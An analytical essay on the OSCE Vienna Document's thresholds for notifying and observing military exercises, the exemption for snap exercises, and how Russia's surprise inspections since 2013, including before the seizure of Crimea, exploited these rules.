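# Russian snap exercises and the notification thresholds of the Vienna Document

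## The Vienna Document's rules for announcing and observing exercises

The Vienna Document is a military transparency agreement among the 57 participating States of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which span North America, Europe, Central Asia and Mongolia. The States promise to tell one another in advance about large military exercises and to let the others send officers to observe even larger ones. They adopted the first version in 1990, and the version in force dates from 2011. Western governments have complained for more than a decade that Russia, a participating State, holds its largest exercises without the announcements and observers that the document is meant to ensure. Much of the dispute is over a few paragraphs about which soldiers count toward the size of an exercise.

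Diplomats call promises of this kind confidence- and security-building measures. They require states to tell their neighbours where units are based, what heavy weapons those units have, and when and why they will leave barracks in large numbers, but they don't limit the size of armies. According to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the OSCE's founding document, which is quoted in the OSCE's *Arms control*, states wanted to reduce the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities" when they lacked clear information about them.

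From across a border, a big exercise looks much like the first days of an invasion: troops leave barracks with fuel and ammunition, headquarters move into the field, and units gather. The OSCE's *A new start for the Vienna Document* (2010) traces the agreement to this problem. In the late Cold War, states wanted to keep the periodic large manoeuvres of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact from serving as cover for a surprise attack. If a government gives the dates, place and size of an exercise six weeks ahead, its neighbours can compare what they see with what was announced. A build-up that was not announced, or that exceeds what was announced, is then a warning in itself.

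Armies train all the time, and a single company is too small to invade a country. Requiring states to announce every exercise would overwhelm foreign ministries with notices that told them little. The threshold therefore limits the duty to forces large enough to begin an offensive. According to the same OSCE account, Cold War planners considered a deployment significant when it exceeded an army corps or at least a division, which has very roughly 10,000 to 15,000 soldiers. The numerical thresholds in the agreements started from that scale.

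The Vienna Document's commitments are politically binding, not legally binding. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), which capped its parties' tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, became an obligation under international law through national ratification. The Vienna Document needed no ratification. A government that breaks it faces questions from the other 56 states in the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body in Vienna that looks after the text, but has no treaty breach to answer for in court. The lack of ratification also lets amendments take effect quickly. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011: achievements and prospects for further updates* notes that they do so on the day the Forum adopts them, unless it decides otherwise. But the Forum works by consensus, so any one state can block a change.

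The legal form of an agreement should not be given too much weight, because Russia stopped co-operating with the legally binding CFE Treaty long before it did so with the politically binding Vienna Document. Anthony's *A relaunch of conventional arms control in Europe?* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the CFE Treaty in December 2007, although the treaty provides for withdrawal but not suspension.

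### From 25,000 troops to 9,000

The Helsinki Final Act set a high first threshold for announcing exercises. Its 35 signatories undertook to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but inviting observers was voluntary. On Soviet territory, the commitment covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along the European borders, according to the U.S. Department of State's introduction to the next agreement, the *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*.

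That agreement took from January 1984 to September 1986 to negotiate. For the first eighteen months the Soviet Union and its allies insisted on general declarations, while NATO wanted notice, observers and inspections. The deadlock broke in late summer 1986, when Moscow signalled that it could accept foreign inspectors on its territory. The delegates stopped the conference clock at their deadline of 19 September and adopted the document on 22 September. The Stockholm Document doubled the notice period to 42 days and cut the notification threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It required states to invite observers to exercises above 17,000 troops, gave states the right to carry out inspections that the receiving state could not refuse, and extended the area covered to the whole European part of the Soviet Union, as far as the Urals. States could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops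 unless they had forecast it a year ahead, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had forecast it two years ahead.

Much of the wording that later caused trouble dates from the 1986 Stockholm text. That text applies to a "single activity" under a "single operational command", requires a divisional structure or two brigades, and exempts a state from the 42 days' notice when the troops have had no advance notice. Negotiators in Vienna kept these phrases with little change.

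The Vienna Document of 1990 kept the Stockholm measures and added a yearly exchange of data on forces and weapons, a programme of military contacts and a procedure for asking about unusual troop movements. Governments reissued it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The 1992 version, written as the Soviet Union's successor states joined, lowered the thresholds to the current 9,000 troops for notification and 13,000 for observation. In 1994 negotiators added other measures of an exercise's size alongside the troop numbers. The 2011 version incorporated nine separate decisions of the Forum, on matters such as briefings during inspections and respect for national holidays, but did not change the troop thresholds.

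The thresholds therefore reflect the size of armies in 1992. By 2010 the OSCE had acknowledged that most exercises no longer reached them, and that the deployments before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia had been too small to require observers. The Forum made one small change in the OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012). A participating State that holds no notifiable exercise in a calendar year must now announce one smaller exercise on its territory in the zone. The state chooses which one, guided by military significance. The rule does not apply to a state that has already announced a large exercise that year.

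### The document at the end of 2026

The 2011 version still formally covers all 57 states. Its final chapter provides for a reissue at least every five years, but the OSCE's *Key documents* records none since 2011, only piecemeal amendments. The OSCE's *Counting weapons, building peace*, written ahead of a security conference in June 2026, defends the old reasoning that states are less likely to misread one another if they share information and accept verification. It also acknowledges that the whole structure of arms control is under pressure.

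Graef (2025) describes the OSCE as in unprecedented crisis, with its military confidence-building severely undermined by Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 16 January 2023 the head of Russia's delegation in Vienna, Konstantin Gavrilov, informed the Forum's chair by letter that Moscow would not take part in the annual data exchange, according to European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). The refusal also makes exercise announcements harder to check. The exchange lists units with their location, peacetime strength and major weapons, so a foreign staff officer who reads that two named brigades will train together can use it to judge whether the announced total is plausible. Without the list, the officer has to rely on satellite pictures and guesswork. Later in 2023 Russia also left the CFE Treaty altogether, and many of the remaining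 parties suspended it.

Russia's delegation still speaks in the Forum, however, and other delegations still press it there to comply with the document. In February 2026 the British counsellor Ankur Narayan reminded the meeting that in early 2022, when states used the document's procedure on unusual military activities to ask about the build-up around Ukraine, Russia had attended none of the required sessions. He ended his speech, *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*, by asking what Russia would now do to make large or prolonged military activities more transparent.

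Russia's position since then leaves little room for an answer. In *Summing up the work of the Informal Working Group*, Zhdanova (2026), Gavrilov's successor, complained that the Norwegian chair of an OSCE working group had moved talks on modernising the Vienna Document into small groups, and said Russia would not recognise anything agreed there. She added that new confidence-building measures would be possible only if the West gave up what she called its destructive course against Russia, and that any talks would have to cover NATO's eastward expansion. On 6 December 2026 she went further and questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in a future arms control mechanism, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026). Consensus is out of reach, so governments will go on arguing about the 2011 text.

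### Which exercises a state must announce

Chapters V and VI of the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (FSC.DOC/1/11) contain the rules for announcing and observing exercises. Under the test in paragraph 40, an exercise's size matters only if the exercise first meets several other conditions.

The Vienna Document defines few of its own terms, so military staffs have had to define them. A detailed example is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006), written for American forces. It covers the 1999 version, but the relevant paragraphs kept their numbering and thresholds in the 2011 version. The guidance is one government's reading and does not bind Russia, but it shows how a large military with good legal advice interpreted the terms, and it was not written with Russian exercises in mind.

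The exercise must happen in the zone of application, which in Russia ends at the Urals, so a manoeuvre of any size in Siberia creates no duty. It must also happen "in the field", which the Joint Chiefs equate with "out of garrison". Soldiers who are permanently based in the zone and take part from their barracks do not count. According to the American guidance, Washington read the phrase this way because it wanted to remain free to use its European bases as staging areas for operations elsewhere.

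States measure each exercise separately against the notification threshold. The Joint Chiefs understand a single activity as a self-contained one, and where several exercises form a series, each is notifiable only if it reaches the threshold by itself. Paragraph 40 does not require states to add together exercises that run at the same time or share a scenario. Much of the later dispute stems from this.

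The forces must also be under a single operational command. The Joint Chiefs take this to mean the headquarters with authority to give operational missions to the troops in the field. The headquarters need not be in the field, so a general who directs all the units from a bunker in the capital still meets this condition. Two forces that train in neighbouring districts under commanders with no common superior for the exercise count as two separate exercises.

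The troops must form a division, or at least two brigades or regiments, which may come from different divisions. In American practice, a brigade's field command post counts as the brigade, so 9,500 soldiers gathered around one brigade command post, with no divisional structure above it, would fall outside the rule despite their number.

**Size.** An exercise that meets all of those conditions is notifiable as soon as it involves at least 9,000 troops (including support troops), or 250 battle tanks, or 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 millimetres calibre or more. The threshold can be reached at any time during the exercise, so one that opens with 6,000 soldiers and has 9,100 in the field on its fourth afternoon qualifies.

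The threshold of 9,000 troops counts land forces, including marines in an amphibious role, airmobile troops and paratroopers, but not air force or navy personnel. The announcement covers aircraft only if planners expect 200 or more sorties, excluding helicopter sorties, and aircraft do not add to the troop count. It includes little about ships beyond whether they will fire at targets ashore or otherwise support the landing force. A purely naval or purely air exercise needs no announcement, however many people take part. A headline figure for a Russian exercise may include sailors, aircrew and civilian agencies, so it cannot be compared directly with the Vienna threshold.

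Landings follow a stricter rule because of what the Joint Chiefs call their offensive potential. States must give notice of any amphibious landing, helicopter landing or parachute assault involving at least 3,000 troops, and the structural condition does not apply. Once the troops are on the ground and operating as ordinary land forces, the ordinary thresholds apply again. Paragraph 40 applies the same thresholds as for an exercise to transfers of forces into or across the zone to a point where they concentrate.

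| Measure of size | The host State must announce from | It must also invite observers from |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery of 100 mm or more | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in a landing or parachute assault | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The Vienna Document requires states to announce exercises of at least 9,000 troops and to invite foreign observers to those of at least 13,000. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reports this correctly, but many commentators give 13,000 as the threshold for announcement. This is probably an innocent mistake, since 13,000 was the notification threshold in the Stockholm Document and is also the number over which governments have quarrelled most in public. However, it obscures the exercises that fall between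 the two thresholds. If 11,000 soldiers exercise under one command, neighbouring states are entitled to six weeks' notice and a full description, but not to send observers.

### Who announces, when, and what

Under paragraph 39, the host State must announce an exercise on its territory even if none of its own soldiers take part. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a large American exercise in Germany, which Germany must announce. Troops of all nationalities count together towards the notification threshold. A visiting state must make its own announcement only when its contingent alone reaches that threshold, in which case the other governments receive two announcements of the same exercise.

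Paragraph 38 requires states to give notice of a notifiable exercise at least 42 days before it starts. In American practice, the start is the first day of the first phase, normally the deployment, even if the force is still below the threshold that day. Paragraph 41 relaxes this deadline for exercises that begin without warning to the troops. Other states should already know about planned exercises, because each state circulates a calendar every November listing the notifiable activities it expects to hold the following year.

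In the announcement, the host State gives the name and general purpose of the exercise, the states involved, the level of command in charge and the dates. It then reports troops for each state, the number and type of divisions or other formations, tanks, armoured combat vehicles, anti-tank missile launchers on armoured vehicles, artillery and helicopters. If aircraft are involved, it also reports planned sorties and their general purpose. It gives the coordinates of the exercise area and describes each phase, with dates. Some entries are less precise than they look. For example, the Joint Chiefs tell American staffs to use generic terms for levels of command and for air missions, and to write "air to ground" where the plan has "battlefield air interdiction".

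Paragraph 46.2, near the end of the form, requires the State to give the exercise's relationship to other notifiable activities. This is the closest the text comes to requiring a State to disclose whether an exercise is part of something bigger, but it covers only links to other notifiable activities. If an exercise of 10,000 troops takes place next to one of 7,000 under a separate command, the smaller exercise is not notifiable and the host State need not mention it.

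### Observers, ceilings and inspections

Under paragraph 47.4, the host State must invite all other participating States to observe any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The thresholds for armoured combat vehicles and artillery are the same as for notification, so an exercise that reaches either one requires both notification and an invitation to observers. The host sends the invitation with the notification. Each invited State may send up to two observers, whom the host briefs and escorts according to a programme it has prepared.

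Observers can see what an announcement cannot convey, such as whether the units match their description, how they fight together and what they seem to be practising. The host can shape the tour, but with up to 112 foreign officers in the area, it is hard to hide that an exercise is twice its declared strength. A government with something to conceal therefore has much more reason to stay below 13,000 troops, the threshold for inviting observers, than below 9,000, the threshold for announcing the exercise.

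Paragraph 67 limits how often a state may hold large exercises. In one calendar year it may hold no more than six notifiable activities of more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks each, and no more than three of those may exceed 25,000 troops or 400 tanks. It may not run more than three activities above the 13,000 level at the same time. It may hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in three calendar years, and must forecast it well in advance. (Anthony gives the interval as two years, which was the rule in 1992.) These limits are the only part of the scheme that restrains military activity itself. But they rely on the same definitions as the other rules, so an exercise that escapes notification does not count towards the limits.

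Paragraphs 74 to 80 give each participating State the right to inspect an area in another's part of the zone, either to check declared numbers or because it suspects that a notifiable activity is under way. The receiving state must admit the inspectors but may keep them away from sensitive points. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

Three inspections a year is very few for a country the size of Russia, and states tend to use them early. The OSCE's account of 2010 describes a "usual run" on inspections at the beginning of the year. Once the three are used, no state has the right to another until January, and Russia's yearly strategic exercises fall in late summer or autumn. A team of at most four inspectors has at most 48 hours to inspect an area that can be as large as an army-level exercise needs. It can confirm that tanks are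 in the announced locations, but counting soldiers to within a few hundred is much harder.

Paragraph 16 provides a further remedy that does not use up an inspection. A government worried by unusual and unscheduled military activity can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, and can then call a meeting with the state concerned or with all participating States. The procedure produces answers only if the other state chooses to give them, and Russia stayed away from its meetings in 2022.

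### A planned exercise of 14,200 troops

Suppose a participating State has planned an exercise with 14,200 land troops and 240 tanks. Three brigades take part under one headquarters, on training grounds west of the Urals. The first units move into the field on 20 September and the last leave on 24 September, dates that everyone involved has known for months.

The exercise takes place in the zone and outside garrisons. It is one self-contained activity under a single operational command, and its three brigades meet the structural requirement of two. Its 240 tanks are ten short of the notification threshold, but meeting any one threshold is enough, and its 14,200 troops are far above the threshold of 9,000. The host State must therefore announce the exercise no later than 9 August, 42 days before the start, and should have listed it in the calendar it circulated the previous November.

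The host State must also invite observers from all 56 other participating States, because the exercise involves more than 13,000 troops, even though it has fewer than 300 tanks. The exercise counts as one of the six activities above 13,000 troops that the host State may hold that year, but it is too small to count towards the limit of three above 25,000. An exercise's length matters only when the troops have had no advance notice, so the five days make no difference here.

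Small changes in an exercise's size or makeup can change which obligations apply. If 2,000 of the 14,200 are sailors and air force personnel, the count drops to 12,200, and the host State must still announce the exercise but need not invite observers. If 5,000 of the soldiers come from an ally, the host State's duties stay the same and the ally has none, because its contingent is below 9,000. With 9,500 soldiers, the ally would also have to send an announcement. A force of 8,900 troops with the same 240 tanks would require neither an announcement nor observers, but ten more tanks would make an announcement necessary.

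The host State could also leave the exercise unchanged and declare 12,900 troops. The other governments would get six weeks' notice, a map and a description of the phases, but would not be invited to observe. To prove that they were owed an invitation, they would need to have an inspection still available in September, and the four inspectors would have to show within two days that at least 100 more soldiers were in the field than the host State had declared.

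## The exemption for exercises called without warning, and Russia's use of it since 2013

Paragraph 41 of the Vienna Document exempts exercises "carried out without advance notice to the troops involved" from the 42 days' notice. A host State that does not want observers at an exercise of 14,200 troops can therefore keep the date from its own soldiers, which is easier than declaring only 12,900 troops. Officers call these exercises snap exercises or alerts. Russia calls its own version surprise combat readiness inspections, and since 2013 it has used them to move as many as 160,000 people at a few hours' notice.

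### What the exemption relaxes

Paragraph 41 of the Vienna Document exempts snap exercises only from the six-week notification deadline. Under paragraph 41.1, a State that holds a snap exercise above the notification threshold must still notify the others when the troops start. Commentators often claim, wrongly, that snap exercises fall outside the document or that states need not announce them at all. The 1999 edition, which the European history archive CVCE (2005) reproduces, contains a single notification form for planned and snap exercises, so other governments should receive the same details in either case.

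Notification of a snap exercise comes too late for other states to prepare. A neighbour with six weeks' notice can ask questions and plan its satellite coverage, but one notified as the first columns leave barracks can only check what is already happening. Late notice still has some value because it commits the host to a troop number, an area and an end date. The host then needs to explain any troops who stay past that date or appear outside that area.

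The Vienna Document also requires states to report large temporary increases in a unit's personnel 42 days ahead. As with exercises called without warning, states may report a sudden increase late, but they must still report it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruct American forces to report an increase that comes without advance notice no later than when it happens.

Paragraph 58 does exempt the host from inviting observers to a snap exercise, unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. After that, observers are entitled to attend for as long as the exercise stays at or above the observation threshold.

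An annex to the 1999 edition sets a timetable for this. The host sends its invitations with the notification, and the invited States have three days to reply. For a planned exercise, they have until 21 days before the event. A State that calls a five-day exercise without warning should therefore invite observers on the first morning, collect the replies over the next three days and receive the observers as the fourth day begins.

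The timetable depends on the host's honesty about the end date. A host that announces a 70-hour exercise does not have to invite observers at the start. If it then extends the exercise to a week, observers become entitled to attend from the 73rd hour, but by then nobody has been invited, received a programme or booked a flight. The annex sets no separate deadline for an invitation that becomes due during an exercise.

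### Why armies wanted it

An army that has to fight at short notice needs to know how many of its vehicles will start on an ordinary day, how long its soldiers take to return from leave, and whether its ammunition is where the inventory lists it. It can't learn this from an announced exercise, because a brigade commander with six weeks' notice will repair the vehicles, cancel leave and borrow whatever is missing from a neighbouring brigade. If the army notified every foreign ministry in Europe, the brigade would soon hear about the exercise too.

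During the Cold War, the exemption served NATO's interests as much as the Soviet Union's. Western planners assumed that the Warsaw Pact might attack with little warning, so NATO units practised leaving their barracks at all hours. Blackwill and Legro's *Constraining Ground Force Exercises* (1989) describes a general dilemma in which limits on exercises might make it easier for NATO to respond to Eastern aggression but might also degrade the West's ability to defend itself. A government had to judge which effect was larger. Alerts are the hardest case for such limits, because a force that cannot practise reacting to surprise is more exposed to it.

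The exemption dates from the Stockholm Document, and negotiators never tightened it. The 1990 Vienna Document, in the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, contains it in almost the same words as the current version, including the 72-hour limit. Governments lowered the troop thresholds in 1992 but left the exemption unchanged.

The exemption in paragraph 41 also has no upper limit on troop numbers, so it applies in the same way to a division of 12,000 and to the forces of two military districts. The drafters probably had in mind something like a test of whether a division can leave its base, for which three days is a sensible allowance.

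### "The troops involved"

An exercise qualifies for the exemption only if the troops taking part had no advance notice of it, and foreign governments have no way to check whether they did.

The Vienna Document doesn't define "the troops involved". On the narrowest reading, they are the soldiers who leave barracks. Some people always know earlier, because the General Staff has to choose the units, reserve training grounds, find railway wagons and decide what the exercise is meant to test. For a movement of 100,000 people, this takes weeks or months. If the district commander knows but his brigade commanders do not, the exercise is a surprise to nearly everyone in it. The document does not distinguish this from an exercise that the brigade commanders know about and their men do not, which is arguably still without notice to the troops, though it no longer tests much.

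The exemption does not require the host to show when it issued the order or to whom, or to explain why surprise was necessary. Inspectors may survey an area and the forces in it, but they have no right to read orders or question staff officers about earlier planning meetings. Outsiders may notice preparations, such as new tents at a training ground or an airspace closure published days ahead, but these would show only that planners knew the date, not that the soldiers did.

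A government can therefore plan a snap exercise as carefully as any other. It could set the date a year ahead, to coincide with a neighbour's election or its own strategic exercise, and still meet the wording of paragraph 41 as long as it did not tell the troops involved in advance.

### The 14,200 troops again, without warning

In another version of the previous section's planned exercise of 14,200 troops and 240 tanks, the soldiers do not learn of it until 00:00 on 20 September.

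In the first version, the exercise lasts 70 hours and ends at ten in the evening on 22 September. The host State must send a full notification on 20 September but need not invite observers. In the second version, the exercise lasts 120 hours, until the end of 24 September. The 72-hour exemption from observation expires at the end of 22 September, so observers may watch the last two days.

| | Planned, five days | Snap, 70 hours | Snap, five days |
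|---|---|---|---|
| Notification due | 9 August | 20 September | 20 September |
| Invitations due | 9 August | None | 20 September |
| Replies due | 30 August | None | 23 September |
| Observers may watch | 20 to 24 September | Never | 23 and 24 September |

The host can avoid observers in the longer version too. If it sends 1,300 soldiers home on the evening of 22 September, the exercise is left with 12,900 soldiers and 240 tanks, which is below the observation threshold. The remaining troops can keep training for as long as the host likes.

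Other States can still request an inspection if any of the year's three inspections is left. The receiving State must admit the team within 36 hours of the request. A government that reacted very quickly and made its request at 02:00 on 20 September could have inspectors in the country by 14:00 on 21 September, with 32 hours of the shorter exercise left to observe. The procedure for unusual military activities is slower. The answer to a question sent at the same time would be due at 02:00 on 22 September, and any meeting to discuss it would probably take place after the troops had left.

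### Whether the ceilings apply

Paragraph 67 limits how many large exercises a State may hold, and paragraph 70 forbids any exercise of more than 40,000 troops that the State has not forecast well in advance. If these limits cover snap exercises, they severely restrict Russia's practice. Otherwise, a State may hold snap exercises of any size as often as it likes.

The limits apply to activities "subject to prior notification". A footnote in the 1990 text explains that phrase by reference to the chapter on prior notification, which also contains the exemption for snap exercises. That chapter calls these exercises "notifiable military activities" and exempts them only from notification "42 days in advance". On this reading, a snap exercise above the threshold is an ordinary notifiable activity with a later deadline, so it counts toward the limits.

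The plain meaning of "prior" counts against this, because a State that notifies an exercise as it begins has not notified it beforehand. A footnote in the 1999 edition defines "notifiable" as "subject to notification", without the word "prior", which leaves some room to argue that the ceilings cover fewer exercises than the notification rule does.

Under paragraph 70, a State must forecast an exercise of more than 40,000 troops by 15 November of the second calendar year before it, and list it again in the calendar it circulates the following November. For an exercise in February 2014, those dates were 15 November 2012 and 15 November 2013. A government could in theory tell the 56 other States about an exercise without telling its own troops, but the troops would be unlikely to remain unaware of it. So if the ceilings apply to snap exercises, they come close to banning those of more than 40,000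 troops in the zone. It is hard to believe that the negotiators meant to permit unlimited surprise exercises while requiring two years' warning of planned ones, but it is also odd that they would have imposed such a ban without mentioning alerts anywhere in the chapter.

The first reading fits the structure of the text better, but no official interpretation appears to settle the matter.

### Shoigu's revival of the practice

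Sergei Shoigu became Russia's defence minister in November 2012, and in February 2013 he revived surprise inspections, which Russian forces had not held on any significant scale for about twenty years. The first involved roughly 7,000 people, including airborne troops and units of the Central Military District. Valery Gerasimov, the new chief of the General Staff, afterwards spoke openly about its failures, including poor shooting and equipment that broke down. Inspections are meant to find such faults, and there is little reason to doubt that the army needed this one.

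The procedure has stayed much the same since. The president or the minister gives the order, usually early in the day, and the General Staff passes it to the districts, fleets and service branches concerned. Units go to full readiness, draw ammunition and leave their bases. Many then travel long distances by rail, road or air to unfamiliar training grounds, where they fire live ammunition. Inspectors from Moscow grade the units. The ministry publishes headline figures for people, vehicles, aircraft and ships, often within hours of the order.

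Those figures include sailors and aircrew, and probably also many soldiers who went to full readiness without leaving barracks, so they can't be compared directly with the Vienna thresholds. They may also be false. Norberg and Simpson (2021), in *Zapad 2021 and Russia's Potential for Warfighting*, call the ministry's exercise data vague, sometimes inconsistent and nearly impossible to verify from independent open sources. They add that Russia may have reason to inflate its strength in order to intimidate.

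A snap exercise gives Russia's defence ministry an opportunity to misstate the number of people involved. If a State claims that 150,000 people took part in a surprise inspection and treats it as exempt, no foreign observers are there to check the figure.

In March 2013 Vladimir Putin ordered a second inspection, around the Black Sea, at four in the morning while flying home from a summit in South Africa. It involved about 7,000 people and some three dozen ships, and the Kremlin pointed out that an exercise of that size required no advance notice. In July the army called out 160,000 people in Siberia and the Far East, in what Russian officials described as the largest exercise since Soviet times. The Vienna Document did not apply, because the whole exercise took place east of the Urals.

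### February 2014

On the afternoon of 26 February 2014, four days after Ukraine's parliament removed President Viktor Yanukovych, Putin ordered an inspection of the Western Military District and parts of the Central one. Shoigu put the force at about 150,000 people and 880 tanks, and said the inspection had nothing to do with events in Ukraine. Before dawn the next day, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. On 28 February they took control of Crimea's main airports.

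The inspection masked this operation in two ways. Large forces moving near Ukraine's northern and eastern borders drew the attention of Kyiv and Western intelligence services away from the south. Transport aircraft and airborne units were also moving across western Russia, which made the flights carrying soldiers toward Crimea harder to identify.

Under the 72-hour rule, the period without observers ended on the afternoon of 1 March. That day, the upper house of Russia's parliament authorised the use of force in Ukraine, and Crimea was already largely under Russian control. The inspection continued until 3 March.

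Earlier access for observers would probably not have prevented the seizure of Crimea. The operation ran mainly from the Black Sea Fleet's bases on the peninsula and from southern Russia, while the snap exercise covered other districts, so observers would have been watching the wrong units. The exemption in paragraph 41 did harm because it let Russia present the build-up as a routine test of readiness, and for the first few days nobody could show that it was anything else. Without the exemption, the unannounced movement of so large a force would itself have been a warning.

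The tank figure also helps show whether the exercise was large enough to require notification. Nobody outside the Russian ministry knows how many of the 150,000 were land troops in the field west of the Urals, but 880 tanks are more than three times the notification threshold of 250. Even if half of them had stayed at their bases or east of the Urals, the rest would have required notification at the start of the exercise, provided that they exercised together under one command.

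### March 2015 and the view from Norway

The March 2015 inspection began in the far north on 16 March, when Putin put 38,000 people from the Northern Fleet and units of the Western Military District on alert. Within days the defence ministry had widened the inspection to airborne troops and other forces from Kaliningrad to the Pacific, raising the total to about 80,000. It ended on 21 March.

Norway was holding its own exercise, Joint Viking, at the time. It brought 5,000 Norwegian soldiers to Finnmark, the county that borders Russia, and was the largest exercise there since the 1960s. It was too small to require notification, but the Norwegian forces had planned and publicised it long in advance.

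From the Norwegian side of the border, the Russian inspection can be interpreted fairly mildly. The Northern Fleet guards most of Russia's missile submarines at its home on the Kola Peninsula, so it has good reason to test how fast it can react when a neighbour's army gathers nearby. The forces went home after six days. Norberg and Simpson similarly treat Russian exercises as peacetime training that shows an army what works and what does not, and they deliberately leave the question of political signals to others.

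NATO has judged the practice as a whole much more harshly. In 2015 its then secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, argued that Russia had used snap exercises to seize Crimea and to hide the movement of forces toward Ukraine. An article in War on the Rocks describes large no-notice exercises as a way for Russia to test how the West responds to unexpected troop movements, and calls them destabilising by definition. That last claim goes too far, because the Vienna Document expressly permits such exercises and NATO's members agreed to the exemption. After February 2014, though, Russia's neighbours had to treat each new alert as possible cover for an operation, whatever its real purpose.

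The two interpretations are compatible, because the same inspection can train a fleet, serve as a response to a neighbour's exercise and worry a defence ministry. From outside, harmless and dangerous inspections look alike for the first three days, when paragraph 58 exempts them from observation.

### The record to 2026

Gerasimov said in November 2017 that the armed forces had held 24 large surprise inspections since the practice resumed, which is about five a year. NATO had counted at least 18 in the three years to the end of 2015. If the two used similar definitions, the pace then slowed to about three a year.

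The table lists the best-known inspections. Sizes are Russian figures for all services unless marked otherwise. The last column has many gaps because States send notifications over a closed OSCE network and do not normally publish them, so a gap does not prove that Russia sent none.

| Date | People | Length | Inside the zone? | Notice to other States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 7,000 | Several days | Partly | None due at this size |
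| March 2013 | About 7,000 | Several days | Yes | None due at this size |
| July 2013 | 160,000 | 8 days | No | None due outside the zone |
| February to March 2014 | About 150,000 | 6 days | Mostly | Unclear |
| June 2014 | 65,000 | 8 days | Partly | Unclear |
| March 2015 | 38,000, later about 80,000 | 6 days | Mostly | Unclear |
| September 2015 | 95,000 | 6 days | Partly | Unclear |
| July 2020 | About 150,000 | 5 days | Mostly | Unclear |
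| Spring 2021 | No total; two armies and three airborne formations | At least 3 weeks | Mostly | Unclear; Russia stayed away when Ukraine called a meeting |
| April 2023 | 25,000, mainly navy | About a week | No | None due outside the zone |
| May 2026 | Nearly 65,000 | 3 days | Unclear | No advance announcement; notice at the start unclear |

Several of these inspections came just before the strategic exercise, the planned manoeuvre that ends the Russian army's training year. In September 2014 an inspection in the Far East finished the day before Vostok 2014 began. The September 2015 inspection ended two days before Tsentr 2015 began in the same military district. Another, at the end of August 2016, came less than a week before Kavkaz 2016. Norberg concluded that the army used inspections to assemble forces for the strategic exercise. In July 2020 the ministry more or less confirmed this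 when it described that month's inspection as part of the preparation for Kavkaz 2020.

Holding a surprise inspection before a strategic exercise makes military sense, because troops have to reach the training area and an alert is a realistic way to send them. It can also limit what neighbouring states learn. Moving a large force to a point of concentration itself requires notice, normally 42 days ahead. That deadline does not apply if the force moves under a surprise inspection, so the strategic exercise can open with many of its troops already in place. The exercise's declared strength need not include units that took part only in the inspection.

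Of Russia's surprise inspections, the one in spring 2021 least fit the idea of a snap exercise. Over several weeks, Russia moved two armies and three airborne formations toward its western borders and into Crimea. Ukraine asked for an explanation under the Vienna Document's procedure on unusual military activities. On 22 April Shoigu announced that the surprise inspection had achieved its aims and ordered the troops back to base, though many left their heavy equipment behind. By the third week the soldiers plainly had notice of the exercise, whatever they had known on the first day, and the exemption from observation had expired long before.

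The nuclear exercise of May 2026 was much closer to what the drafters had allowed for. Russia held it without prior announcement and ended it after three days, so it may not have lasted more than 72 hours. Nearly 65,000 troops took part, but if most of them belonged to the missile forces, the fleets and the long-range air force, few were land forces in the Vienna Document's sense, and the exercise may have been below the notification threshold.

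### What notification would have cost

Belarus, Russia's closest ally, has shown that a State can give notice of a readiness check without losing the element of surprise, by sending the notice after the troops have been called out. In early February 2025 it informed the other States of a snap exercise that was already under way, according to BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025). The notice covered the exercise's aims, timing and number of participants, and the defence ministry stressed that it was voluntary.

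The Moscow think tank PIR Center (2022) similarly argues that Russia could address some Western concerns without any change to the Vienna Document, by making its unannounced readiness checks more transparent and opening major exercises to full observation. This suggests that the military need for surprise does not explain Russia's secrecy once a check has begun.

The 72-hour rule doesn't explain the absence of observers either. Almost all the large inspections in the table lasted five days or more, so any that still had 13,000 land troops in the field under one command on the fourth day should have been open to observers from then on. NATO said in 2017 that Russia had not opened a single exercise to mandatory observation since the end of the Cold War. If Russia was following the rules, each inspection must have consisted of smaller exercises that did not count as one. The ministry's own description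 from July 2020 suggests this. It divided an inspection of about 150,000 people into 56 drills at 35 training grounds and a number of sea ranges, an average of fewer than 2,700 people per drill.

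## Dividing one manoeuvre into parts below the thresholds

The Vienna Document applies its thresholds to each exercise separately, so a state can declare one coordinated manoeuvre as several exercises, each too small to require observers or even notification. A state can do this even when its troops have known about the manoeuvre for months. Western officials and analysts accuse Russia of splitting the strategic exercises that end its training year.

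### Separate commands

The planned exercise had three brigades under one headquarters, with 14,200 troops and 240 tanks in total. The host State could instead put two of the brigades, with 8,000 troops and 150 tanks, under one general, and the third, with 6,200 troops and 90 tanks, under another. The two forces would train on neighbouring grounds on the same five days. Neither would reach 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, so the host State would not have to announce either exercise or invite observers.

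Dividing the manoeuvre gains the host more than falsely declaring 12,900 troops would, because it doesn't have to give the other States even six weeks' notice. It also doesn't have to answer the question in paragraph 46.2 about links to other notifiable activities, because it submits no notification. The yearly duty to announce one smaller exercise doesn't help the other States either, because the host can choose one unrelated to these two.

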